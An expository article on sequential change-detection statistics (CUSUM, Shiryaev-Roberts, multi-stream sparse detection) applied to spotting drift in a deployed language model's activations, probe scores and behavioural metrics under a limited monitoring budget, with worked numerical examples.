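# Detecting sparse drift inside a deployed AI model on a limited monitoring budget: what sequential change detection theory predicts

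## The monitoring problem and its basic terms

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect a change in the distribution of a data stream as early as possible, with few false alarms. Observations arrive one at a time, and after each one the observer either raises an alarm or waits for the next. Waiting provides more evidence, which reduces the risk of a false alarm, but it delays the detection of a real change.

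Sequential change detection began in factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's charts of the 1920s and 1930s raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits, and in 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up evidence over many measurements. Both men cared more about ease of use on the factory floor than about theory, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026). Work on optimal methods came later. Shiryaev's *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (1963) treated the time of the change as random, while Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971) assumed nothing about it and planned for the worst case. Much of Lorden's early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024).

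A company that runs a language model has a similar problem. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes using the same tools: compute a score from every interaction, estimate how the score normally behaves, and raise an alarm when that behavior changes permanently.

### A running example

Suppose a language model serves one million requests a day. Its operator can log any of K = 10,000 internal quantities, each of which yields one number per request, but only q = 10 of them on any one request. At some unknown moment, exactly one of the quantities shifts by one standard deviation. Reading every quantity once takes 1,000 requests, or about a minute and a half of traffic, and a single reading of a quantity provides little evidence of whether it has shifted. These figures are illustrative, but their proportions are plausible.

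The most basic internal quantity is an activation, a number that a neural network computes while it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of activations for each token. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a linear classifier with 5,377 parameters, one weight for each of 5,376 activations plus a constant. In that model, 10,000 activations is less than two layers' worth at a single token.

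A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a score for some property, such as whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train probes on labeled examples, and Google now uses such probes in its public Gemini models. Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. The best probes in that paper cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a second language model classifying the same text.

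Behavioural metrics, by contrast, measure what the model does, such as the share of requests it refuses, how often users correct it, or its error rate for some group of users. Xie would start with these because internal readings are specific to one model and outsiders often cannot access them.

Monitoring has a budget because reading activations out of the server takes time, even though the model has already computed them. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library for reading activations in live service. The serving software mixes tokens from many requests into one batch, so the library has to work out which row of numbers belongs to which request, copy that row out of the accelerator's memory and pass it to a probe. When the probe runs in line with text generation, the added time per step is roughly the number of layer-and-token positions it reads, multiplied by the time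 to copy one row and run the probe on it. When the probe runs alongside generation, readings wait in a queue, by default 32 entries long. Once the queue is full, the oldest reading is dropped, so an operator who tries to log everything loses data without choosing which readings to lose.

For simplicity, the example budgets single activations. Copying a row retrieves all of that layer's activations at once, so a real budget would count positions, probes or storage instead. The mathematics is the same whatever the unit, provided that the operator can observe only a few of the K streams at each step.

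### Three things called drift

"Drift" can mean a change in the system, in its inputs, or in its behaviour on the same inputs. These changes can occur together or separately, and a detector that receives only one stream of numbers cannot distinguish them.

System drift means that the model's weights (its learned parameters) or the software around them have changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while customers keep calling the same address. An outside user may be getting a different model under the old name, which *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls version drift, or the same model with different filters and default settings, which it calls product drift.

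The operator knows about planned updates but not about bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one such bug. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began to send about 0.8% of requests for the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, after user complaints revealed degradation that its own evaluations had missed.

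System drift can also make monitoring instruments unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, then updated the models and tested the same frozen probes again, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Duan defined a large drop as a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, caused large drops in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused them in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but had moved to a different direction in the activations. A shifted probe score may therefore mean only that the probe is out of date. Conversely,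 a probe can stay fairly stable even when fine-tuning targets the behavior it detects, as the refusal probes did after fine-tuning aimed at refusals.

Input drift is a change in the requests that users send to an unchanged model. Machine-learning engineers call it data drift, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes it from concept drift, in which the right answer to a given input changes. Input drift matters for monitoring internal quantities because activations depend on the input text. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A new customer who pastes in whole documents could therefore set off an alarm even though the model has not changed.

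Behavioural drift is a change in a system's outcomes on the same inputs. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures it as D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)], where g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t of the system gives to request x: answer, abstain, escalate or authorize an action. If 12 out of 1,000 stored requests go from an answer to an abstention after an update, D is 0.012. The measure misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, since both count as answers. *Auditing a Moving Target* describes a study in which researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in mathematics, code and the handling of sensitive questions.

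Users can see behaviour drift even when the model and its servers stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the products built around the model. The API and the inference layer were unaffected.

Replaying a fixed set of prompts eliminates input drift but misses any changes the prompts do not cover. For simplicity, the running example instead assumes steady traffic, so the shifted stream reflects a change in the system.

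### Streams, baselines and evidence

A stream is one quantity measured repeatedly, giving values X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, with one value per request in the example. Its baseline f₀ is the distribution it follows before any change. Here the baseline is Gaussian, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so typical readings look like 0.3, −1.1, 0.8. The change point ν is the time of the first observation that follows the new distribution, f₁, though some authors define it as the time of the last observation before the change. If ν = 500,001, the baseline holds for the first half million requests and the change occurs at noon on the first day.

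Textbook theory assumes that the observations on each side of the change point are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Identically distributed means that every observation comes from the same distribution, as with repeated rolls of one die. Independent means that earlier observations don't help predict later ones. Conversations with a language model aren't independent in this sense, since a user's next message depends on the last answer, and Xie models them as dependent.

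The likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures how much more probable a reading x is after the change than before it. For a Gaussian stream whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is μx − μ²/2. If μ = 1, a reading of 2 has a log-likelihood ratio of 1.5, which makes it about 4.5 times as probable after the change. A reading of 0 has a log-likelihood ratio of −0.5, which mildly favors the baseline. The logarithms add when readings are independent, so the readings 2, 0 and 1 give a total of 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The two classical detection procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, build on such running totals.

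How fast the total grows after a change depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀,

I = ∫ f₁(x) log [f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx,

which is simply the average log-likelihood ratio of one observation after the change. For the Gaussian shift it equals μ²/2: 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation, but only 0.125 for a shift of half that size. Halving the shift quarters the information per observation. Before the change the average is −μ²/2, so the total drifts down under the baseline and climbs afterwards.

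Behavioural metrics can provide much less information. Suppose the refusal rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Each refusal then adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total and each non-refusal subtracts about 0.02, so after the change the total rises by about 0.008 per request on average. The operator needs about sixty requests to learn as much from the refusal rate as from one reading of the shifted activation, assuming the operator is monitoring that activation.

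A stopping time T is the time at which a detector raises its alarm, where the decision to stop at step n uses only X₁ to Xₙ. For example, the time of the first reading above 4.75 is a stopping time, but the time of the day's highest reading is not, because it can't be known until the day ends. An operator with a limited monitoring budget also needs a sampling rule, which uses earlier observations to choose the q streams to observe at the next step.

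### Scoring a detector

A simple Shewhart-style detector illustrates how the scores work. It monitors only the affected stream and raises an alarm at the first reading above 4.75. About one reading in a million exceeds that level under the baseline, compared with about one in 11,300 after a shift of one standard deviation.

The average run length (ARL), written E∞[T], is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing ever changes. The operator sets a minimum γ for it. If the operator restarts the detector after each false alarm, the ARL is also the average time between false alarms. This detector has an ARL of about one million requests, so a service with a million requests a day would have about one false alarm a day on average. The average interval would be a hundred days at 10,000 requests a day and 14 minutes at 100 million.

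An average can hide a lot, so the operator may also ask for the probability of a false alarm before a fixed time m. For i.i.d. data and a large ARL, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution under all the popular procedures, as Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, explain. The probability is then about 1 − exp(−m/ARL):

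| Period at one million requests a day | Chance of a false alarm, ARL of one million |
|---|---|
| One hour | 4% |
| One day | 63% |
| One week | 99.9% |

Keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% over a week requires an ARL of about 136 million requests. With dependent data, the time to a false alarm may not follow an exponential distribution, and then the ARL no longer determines these probabilities. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky suggest limiting the probability of a false alarm within every window of a given length, which is generally a stricter condition.

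Detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. For the simple detector, it averages about 11,300 requests, or sixteen minutes, no matter when the change comes, because the detector has no memory. Detectors that accumulate evidence are harder to score because their delay can depend on when the change comes. Halme and Koivunen simulated four of them on a shift of half a standard deviation, and all four were slowest when the change came at the first observation, with their totals still far from the threshold. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) observes that the common criteria differ mainly in how they treat the time of the change.

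Lorden's criterion takes the worst case twice, over every possible change point and over every possible run of data before it:

sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | X₁, …, X_{ν−1}].

Here E_ν is the average when the change occurs at ν, the ⁺ sets negative values to zero, and "ess sup" is the largest value over all past data, ignoring cases of probability zero. *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) also uses the worst change point, but averages over the past data, given that there was no false alarm before the change: sup over ν of E_ν[T − ν | T ≥ ν].

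Lorden's delay can be much longer than Pollak's. For example, suppose a detector raises an alarm when the sum of the last 100 readings passes 50. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum usually passes 50 in about 50 requests, and Pollak's delay is close to that. Lorden's is 100, because it allows for past readings so improbably low that no alarm can come until all of them have left the window. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky find this too pessimistic for practical use and prefer Pollak's version. Lorden's makes more sense if an attacker can see the detector's state and use it to time the change.

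Shiryaev's approach is Bayesian. It gives the change point a prior distribution and puts both kinds of error into one number,

P(T < ν) + λ E[(T − ν)⁺],

the probability of a false alarm plus λ times the average delay. With λ = 0.0001, ten thousand requests of delay cost as much as one certain false alarm. A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an average delay of 400 requests then scores 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, and narrowly beats one with a 1% chance and a delay of 900, which scores 0.10. The prior is the difficulty. An operator who is about to install an update can put a rough probability on trouble tonight, but a silent bug like the routing error of August 2025 comes with no such number. For changes of that kind the usual course is to fix a minimum ARL and make Lorden's or Pollak's delay as small as possible.

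## CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts on a single stream

The simple detector, which tests each reading separately, takes about 11,300 requests to detect a shift of one standard deviation. CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts detects the same shift in about 25 requests, with the same average run length of one million requests, if the operator reads the affected stream on every request. Both procedures assume that readings are independent and that the operator knows the baseline f₀ and the post-change distribution f₁.

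### Two ways to handle an unknown change point

Write Lᵢ = f₁(Xᵢ)/f₀(Xᵢ) for the likelihood ratio of reading i. Suppose first that the change can only have come at reading k. The readings before k follow f₀ whether or not the change happened, so their densities cancel. After n readings, the likelihood ratio of "a change at k" against "no change" is the product

L_k × L_{k+1} × … × L_n.

In practice k is unknown, so there are n such products, one for each possible change point. CUSUM uses the largest, and Shiryaev-Roberts uses their sum.

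CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is usually written in logarithms:

W_n = max(0, max over k ≤ n of (log L_k + … + log L_n)).

The zero covers the possibility that no change has happened yet. Every sum in the formula ends with log L_n, so the best sum at step n is either the best sum at step n − 1 plus log L_n, or log L_n by itself. This gives a rule that needs only the previous value:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log L_n), with W₀ = 0.

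Page reached the same rule from a plot of the running total of all the log-likelihood ratios since monitoring began. W_n is the total's current height above its lowest point so far. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) derives the procedure both from this plot and from maximum likelihood.

The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic R_n is the sum of the n products. When reading n arrives, every existing product gains a factor L_n, and one new product, L_n alone, joins the sum for the possibility that the change came just now. Hence R_n = R_{n−1}L_n + L_n, or

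R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × L_n, with R₀ = 0.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) compares the two procedures by writing CUSUM without logarithms. If M is the current value, CUSUM multiplies the next likelihood ratio by max(M, 1), whereas Shiryaev-Roberts multiplies it by M + 1. These updates are almost the same once M is in the hundreds, so the procedures differ mainly before any evidence has built up. Each procedure stores one number per stream, so even 10,000 streams would need very little memory.

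### Six readings by hand

In this example, a stream has a baseline mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and its mean rises by one standard deviation at the fourth reading. For a reading x, log L is therefore x − 0.5.

| Reading number | Value x | log L | L | W | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.3 | 1.85 |
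| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.00 | 1.4 | 8.55 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 1.8 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.95 | 3.4 | 75.5 |

At the second reading, CUSUM's total would be −1.6, so the rule resets it to zero. Shiryaev-Roberts has no reset, so a low reading shrinks its statistic but never brings it to zero. Its value at the second reading is (1 + 0.82) × 0.20 = 0.37. At the fourth reading, the values are 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4 for CUSUM and (1 + 1.85) × 3.00 = 8.55 for Shiryaev-Roberts.

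After the sixth reading, the products for the six possible change points are 4.95, 6.05, 29.96, 22.20, 7.39 and 4.95. They add up to R = 75.5. The largest is 29.96, whose logarithm is W = 3.4. It corresponds to a change at the third reading, which is one reading too early, because the third reading, 0.8, is slightly more probable after the shift than before it. The best-fitting change point is therefore only a rough guide to when the shift began.

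### Shiryaev's posterior odds

Taking the maximum is a natural way to deal with an unknown k. Adding up the products looks more arbitrary, but it follows from Shiryaev's Bayesian formulation. Suppose that at each step, if the change has not happened yet, it happens with probability ρ. The prior probability of a change at k is then ρ(1 − ρ)^{k−1}, and the probability of no change in the first n steps is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds that the change has already happened are

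Σ over k ≤ n of ρ(1 − ρ)^{k−1} × (L_k × … × L_n), divided by (1 − ρ)ⁿ.

If we divide these odds by ρ and let ρ go to zero, every power of (1 − ρ) tends to 1, and the limit is the plain sum of products, R_n.

For a small ρ, the posterior odds are roughly ρ × R_n. If the operator expects a silent bug about once in a million requests, the six readings above bring the odds of a change to 75.5 in a million, or about 1 in 13,000. The odds would be about even at R_n = 1,000,000.

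Shiryaev proved that, under this prior, raising an alarm when the posterior probability of a change reaches a fixed level gives the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of a false alarm. After a change, the log odds of a change grow by about I + |log(1 − ρ)| per reading. The first term is the information in the reading, and the second arises because the prior makes a change more likely as time passes. When ρ is one in a million, the second term is negligible, so an operator with only a vague idea of ρ loses little by using R instead.

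### Setting the threshold

The operator raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold A, and must choose A so that the average run length is at least γ. Setting A = γ guarantees this.

Under the baseline, the average likelihood ratio of a reading is exactly 1:

E∞[L] = ∫ f₀(x) × f₁(x)/f₀(x) dx = ∫ f₁(x) dx = 1.

Given the readings up to n − 1, the expected value of R_n is therefore (1 + R_{n−1}) × 1 = R_{n−1} + 1. This makes R_n − n a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. The optional stopping theorem applies because R stays below A until the alarm, so the expected value of R_T − T at the alarm time T equals the starting value, R₀ − 0 = 0. Hence E∞[R_T] = E∞[T]. Since R_T is at least A, E∞[T] ≥ A.

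Shin and colleagues note that such procedures can be naturally interpreted as gambling. In this interpretation, a new gambler with one pound joins the table before each reading, and everyone stakes all their money on a fair bet that multiplies it by L. R is the group's combined wealth. By reading n the gamblers have brought n pounds in total, and because the bets are fair, their expected combined wealth is also n pounds. If they leave only when they hold a million pounds, on average at least a million gamblers must have joined.

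The matching threshold for CUSUM is log γ, about 13.8 for an average run length of one million. The largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, so whenever W reaches log γ, R has reached γ. CUSUM with threshold log γ therefore never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev-Roberts with threshold γ on the same data, and its average run length is at least as long. Halme and Koivunen apply the bound e^b, for a threshold b, to both procedures, but for Shiryaev-Roberts it is correct only if b is a threshold on log R. An operator who set R's threshold to 13.8 would get a false alarm every few dozen readings.

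The martingale argument also limits the probability of early false alarms, which a guarantee on average run length does not. For example, a detector that raises an alarm on the first request half the time, and otherwise waits for two million requests, has an average run length of about one million. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, studies statistics, including R, whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected time elapsed. He shows that a threshold γ on such a statistic keeps the probability of a false alarm by time t to at most t/γ. With γ = 1,000,000, that is at most 1% in the first 10,000 requests. Conversely, he proves that every detector satisfying a stronger version of this guarantee, in which the monitoring period can depend on the data, is equivalent to a threshold on such a statistic.

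Both thresholds keep the average run length above one million, but CUSUM's is much higher than it needs to be. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky give the average run length of Shiryaev-Roberts as about A/ζ, where A is the threshold and ζ, which is between 0 and 1, corrects for how far R overshoots it. For a shift of half a standard deviation, ζ is about 0.75, so a threshold of one million gives an average run length of about 1.3 million. For CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8, a standard approximation gives about 14 million for the same shift, and more than 200 million for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) notes that the two procedures need quite different thresholds for the same false alarm rate. An operator who wants exactly one million has to find CUSUM's threshold by numerical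 calculation or simulation, which gives about 11.2 for a shift of half a standard deviation.

### How short the delay can be

After the change, each reading adds I to CUSUM's total on average. Starting from zero, the total needs about (log γ)/I readings to reach log γ. The logarithm of R climbs at the same rate. More surprisingly, no other detector can do better, to first order. Lai proved that for any procedure with an average run length of at least γ, Pollak's delay is at least

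(log γ)/I × (1 + o(1)),

where o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as γ grows without limit. Lorden's delay is never smaller than Pollak's, so it obeys the same bound.

Any detector amounts to a list of data patterns that trigger an alarm. These patterns must be rare under the baseline to limit false alarms, and common after the change to keep the delay short. A change multiplies a pattern's probability by its likelihood ratio, which is typically about e^{Im} after m readings. Making a one-in-γ event likely requires a likelihood ratio of about γ, and therefore about (log γ)/I readings.

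Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch the proof. If the average run length is at least γ, there must be some moment at which, given no alarm so far, the probability of a false alarm in the next m readings is at most m/γ. If the change occurs at that moment, the probability of an alarm within those m readings is at most about e^{Im} × m/γ, plus the probability that the readings give unusually strong evidence of a change. When m is slightly below (log γ)/I, both terms go to zero as γ grows, so the detector will almost certainly not have raised an alarm after m readings.

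The formula can be far off for realistic values of γ because the factor m, though negligible in the limit, runs into the thousands for small shifts, which is not negligible beside a γ of one million. The table below compares the formula with the worst-case delay of CUSUM when its threshold gives an average run length of exactly one million, according to the same standard approximation.

| Shift, in standard deviations | I | (log γ)/I | Worst-case delay of calibrated CUSUM | Added to the formula by a tenfold longer run length |
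|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 110 | 86 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,760 | 1,500 | 460 |

With the simple threshold of 13.8, CUSUM's delay is close to the formula's, at about 107 readings for a shift of 0.5 and 2,590 for a shift of 0.1. Calibrating the threshold cuts the delay by a fifth for the larger shift and by more than two fifths for the smaller one. At one million requests a day, the formula's 110 readings take about ten seconds and its 2,760 take about four minutes, so an operator who takes a reading at every request on a single stream can find even a small shift quickly. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's plot of readings whose mean shifts by 0.1 at the 500th step, the change is invisible to the eye, but Shiryaev's posterior probability that a change has occurred crosses 0.8 about 500 readings later.

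Making false alarms rarer lengthens the detection delay only slightly. Multiplying the average run length γ by ten adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the numerator, and so 2.3/I readings to the delay, whatever the starting value of γ. For a shift of 0.5, going from one false alarm a day to one every ten days adds 18 readings. Going from one a day to an average run length of 136 million readings, which keeps the weekly chance of a false alarm at 5%, adds about 39.

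Simulations of Shiryaev's rule show the same pattern. Veeravalli and Banerjee report results for a shift of one standard deviation, with a 1% chance of a change at each step. Between two of their settings, the probability of a false alarm falls a thousandfold, from 0.56% to 0.00056%, while the average delay only doubles, from 13.9 readings to 27.6. This increase of 13.7 readings is close to the theoretical prediction of log 1,000 divided by 0.51, or 13.5.

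The size of the shift matters far more. Halving the shift quadruples the delay in the formula, and no choice of threshold offsets the increase.

### What is optimal, and in which sense

Approximate optimality has three grades, all defined as γ grows without limit. A procedure is first-order optimal if the ratio of its delay to the smallest possible delay tends to one. It is second-order optimal if the difference between the two delays stays bounded, and third-order optimal if that difference tends to zero. A first-order optimal procedure could still take hundreds of readings longer than necessary.

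Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is first-order optimal under his worst-case criterion. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe his method, which builds change detectors out of simpler tests. CUSUM is exactly such a collection of tests, with a new one starting at every reading. Each test stops only if the evidence since its start reaches log γ, and under the baseline the probability that it ever stops is at most 1/γ. CUSUM raises an alarm as soon as any test stops. Lorden showed that the average run length is then at least γ, and that the worst-case delay is no longer than the average duration of one test that starts at the change.

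Lorden proved the other half, that no procedure does better, using an older result about Wald's sequential probability ratio test. This test decides between two fixed hypotheses by adding up log-likelihood ratios until the total crosses an upper or lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all tests with the same error probabilities, it needs the fewest observations on average under either hypothesis (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025, *Change, dependence, and discovery*).

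In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal for every average run length γ above 1, not just in the limit. If CUSUM's threshold gives an average run length of exactly γ, no procedure with an average run length of at least γ has a smaller Lorden delay. Ritov found a second proof in 1990, which, according to *Sequential change detection revisited*, lets the time of the change depend on the readings so far.

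The CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts statistics both start at zero and never go negative, so earlier data cannot make either procedure slower to detect a change than it is when the change occurs at the first reading. Each procedure therefore has the same delay under Lorden's criterion as under Pollak's. This does not imply that CUSUM is optimal under Pollak's criterion, because another procedure can have a much smaller Pollak delay than Lorden delay.

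Pollak built such a rival in 1985 by starting the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic at a random value. He drew that value from the stable distribution, somewhat above zero, that the statistic settles into after running for a long time without an alarm. This makes the average delay the same whenever the change comes. He proved that this version is third-order optimal under his criterion. The ordinary version, which starts at zero, is only second-order optimal. Its extra delay is about 1/I in a continuous-time approximation, which is 8 readings for a shift of 0.5 and 200 for a shift of 0.1.

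Pollak's starting distribution is hard to calculate, and as of 2011 nobody had used his version in practice, according to Polunchenko and Tartakovsky. A later variant, Shiryaev-Roberts-r, starts instead from a fixed, chosen number r and is also third-order optimal. *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution* (2009) gives an example with exponential data where this variant is exactly optimal and Pollak's version is not. The example disproves the conjecture that Pollak's version is always best, but its average run lengths are only about two readings, too short for practical use. The general problem of exactly minimizing Pollak's delay was still unsolved in 2011.

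Ordinary Shiryaev-Roberts also has an exact optimality property. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, consider an operator who restarts the detector after every false alarm, and a change that arrives only after many such restarts. For every γ, Shiryaev-Roberts then has the smallest average delay among all procedures with an average run length of at least γ. A long-running service fits these conditions closely if a bug appears months after the operator installs the monitor and false alarms come about once a day in the meantime. The proof uses the link to Shiryaev's rule, which is the optimal Bayesian rule. As ρ approaches zero, the change becomes equally likely to come at any moment, and Shiryaev's rule turns into Shiryaev-Roberts.

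Halme and Koivunen's simulation illustrates both kinds of optimality. They compared CUSUM, Shiryaev-Roberts, and Shiryaev's rule with ρ = 1/1,000 and with ρ = 1/50, using 5,000 simulated runs to set each threshold for an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the smallest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev-Roberts and the two Bayesian rules detected later changes faster. The worst-case delays of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts grew linearly with log γ, with a slope of 1/I = 8, as the theory predicts.

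The differences in delay between the two procedures are small, however. In a continuous-time approximation of the same setting, where delays are roughly 25 to 35 readings, CUSUM is about three readings faster for a change at the start, and Shiryaev-Roberts is less than one reading faster for a late change. An operator who reads one stream on every request could therefore use either procedure. The formula (log γ)/I gives 55 readings here, so it overestimates the delay at this short run length, though it is still a good guide to how the delay grows.

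## Sparse changes across many fully observed streams

This section assumes that the operator can read all 10,000 streams on every request but doesn't know which ones a change affects. If the streams are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add up, so m affected streams provide m × I of information per reading. An operator who knew which streams were affected would run a single CUSUM on their combined log-likelihood ratio, with a delay of about (log γ)/(mI). The methods in this section are designed to get close to that delay when the affected streams are unknown. A limited budget would add to the delay because the operator would also have to search for the affected streams.

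### One affected stream among K

The simplest method runs a separate CUSUM on every stream and raises an alarm when the largest one reaches a threshold. However, false alarms add up across streams. If each CUSUM alone has an average run length of one million requests, 10,000 independent ones together produce a false alarm about every 100 requests, or 10,000 a day.

To bring the overall average run length back to γ, each CUSUM needs an average run length of about Kγ. Its threshold therefore rises from log γ to

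log(Kγ) = log γ + log K,

which is 13.8 + 9.2 = 23.0 in the running example. Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, prove that this threshold is high enough by averaging the K Shiryaev-Roberts statistics. The martingale argument for a single stream applies unchanged to this average, so a threshold of γ on it is enough. When any CUSUM reaches log(Kγ), the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic of that stream is at least Kγ, and the average over all K streams is at least γ. The largest CUSUM therefore never triggers an alarm before the average does. The argument works even if the streams are correlated with each other.

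For a shift of one standard deviation, the extra 9.2 takes about 18 readings to accumulate. Calibrated CUSUM therefore needs about 42 readings when the operator doesn't know which stream is affected, compared with about 24 when the operator does. A better rule could hardly avoid this extra delay, because if any of K streams could be the affected one, a rule can allot only about 1/K of its false-alarm allowance to the data patterns typical of each.

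The operator can divide the allowance unequally. Fellouris and Sokolov give stream k a weight p_k, with weights that sum to one, and a threshold of log γ − log p_k. Suppose the operator gives half the total weight to 100 trusted probes and half to the other 9,900 streams. The added term, −log p_k, falls from 9.2 to 5.3 for each trusted probe, which saves about eight readings. For each of the other streams it rises only to 9.9, which adds about one and a half readings.

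More generally, the extra evidence needed to detect a change is the logarithm of the number of sets of streams that the operator thinks might be affected. There are about e^77 ways to choose 10 streams out of 10,000, so the extra evidence needed is about 77. Ten affected streams also provide ten times as much information as one, so accumulating the extra 77 takes only about 15 readings.

The maximum rule is second-order optimal when exactly one stream changes, because log K does not depend on γ, but this has little bearing on realistic settings. In the running example, the threshold is two thirds higher than it would be for a known stream, and γ would have to reach 10^40 requests for it to be only a tenth higher.

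### Adding up evidence from many streams

The maximum rule wastes evidence when many streams change, because it uses only one stream at a time. In 2010 Yajun Mei proposed adding the K local CUSUMs instead and raising an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. This rule is first-order optimal whichever streams the change affects.

The sum performs badly on sparse changes, however, because each stream's CUSUM never goes below zero and is usually somewhat above it even when nothing has changed. Chan (2017), in *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data*, simulated 10,000 streams with an average run length of about 5,000 and shifts of one standard deviation. The sum needed a threshold of 5,640. When only one stream shifted, the alarm took 246.5 readings on average. By then that stream had contributed only about 123 to the total, and the rest was noise from the other 9,999.

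*Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) shows that, for a threshold h on the sum, the average run length is at least of order e^h × h^(1−K). To guarantee an average run length of γ using this bound, h must exceed log γ by about (K − 1) log h. This excess grows with γ, but more slowly than log γ, so it is compatible with first-order optimality but not with second-order optimality.

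Adding the streams' raw log-likelihood ratios before forming a single CUSUM would be even worse for sparse changes. Each unaffected stream subtracts 0.5 per reading on average, so 9,999 of them far outweigh the one affected stream, which adds 0.5.

The sum of CUSUMs is inefficient partly because it lets every stream have its own change point. If all the affected streams change together, a better statistic uses one starting time for all of them. For each possible starting time, the operator totals each stream's log-likelihood ratios since then and adds up the positive totals. The statistic is the largest of these sums. Fellouris and Sokolov compared the two methods with five streams, two of them affected, and an average run length of 100,000. The average delay was 13.4 readings with the common starting time and 15.3 with the sum of CUSUMs, compared with 10.6 for an operator who knew which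 two streams were affected. Separate change points can still help when a fault spreads gradually from stream to stream, and the sum of CUSUMs needs only one stored number per stream.

A compromise is to add up only the r largest CUSUMs, as one Thompson-sampling procedure for limited budgets also does. This is the maximum rule when r = 1 and Mei's sum when r = K. The top-r sum is first-order optimal when the change affects at most r streams, but the operator has to guess r. In the five-stream simulation, setting r to the correct value of two cut the delay from 15.3 to 14.2.

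### Filtering out the unaffected streams

Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, describe two other filters that the operator can apply to the CUSUMs before adding them up. Hard thresholding replaces every value that isn't above a cutoff with zero. Soft thresholding does the same and also subtracts the cutoff from the values it keeps. Under the baseline, the probability that a CUSUM is above x at a given moment is at most e^(−x). A cutoff of 4.6 therefore lets through at most 100 of 10,000 unaffected streams on average, and a cutoff of 9.2 at most one. High cutoffs suit sparse changes, in which a few streams provide strong evidence. In a dense change, each affected stream may shift so little that its CUSUM stays below the cutoff, and the filter then discards the evidence of the change.

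The mixture rule of Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, filters more smoothly. It supposes that the change affects each stream with probability p₀. If ℓ is a stream's log-likelihood ratio since a common starting time, the stream contributes

log(1 − p₀ + p₀e^ℓ).

With p₀ = 0.01, a stream with ℓ = 2 contributes only 0.06, while a stream with ℓ = 12 contributes 7.4, which is 12 minus log 100. The formula is close to soft thresholding with a cutoff of log(1/p₀). If p₀ = 1/K, the cutoff is log K, so not knowing which stream is affected reduces the evidence instead of raising the threshold.

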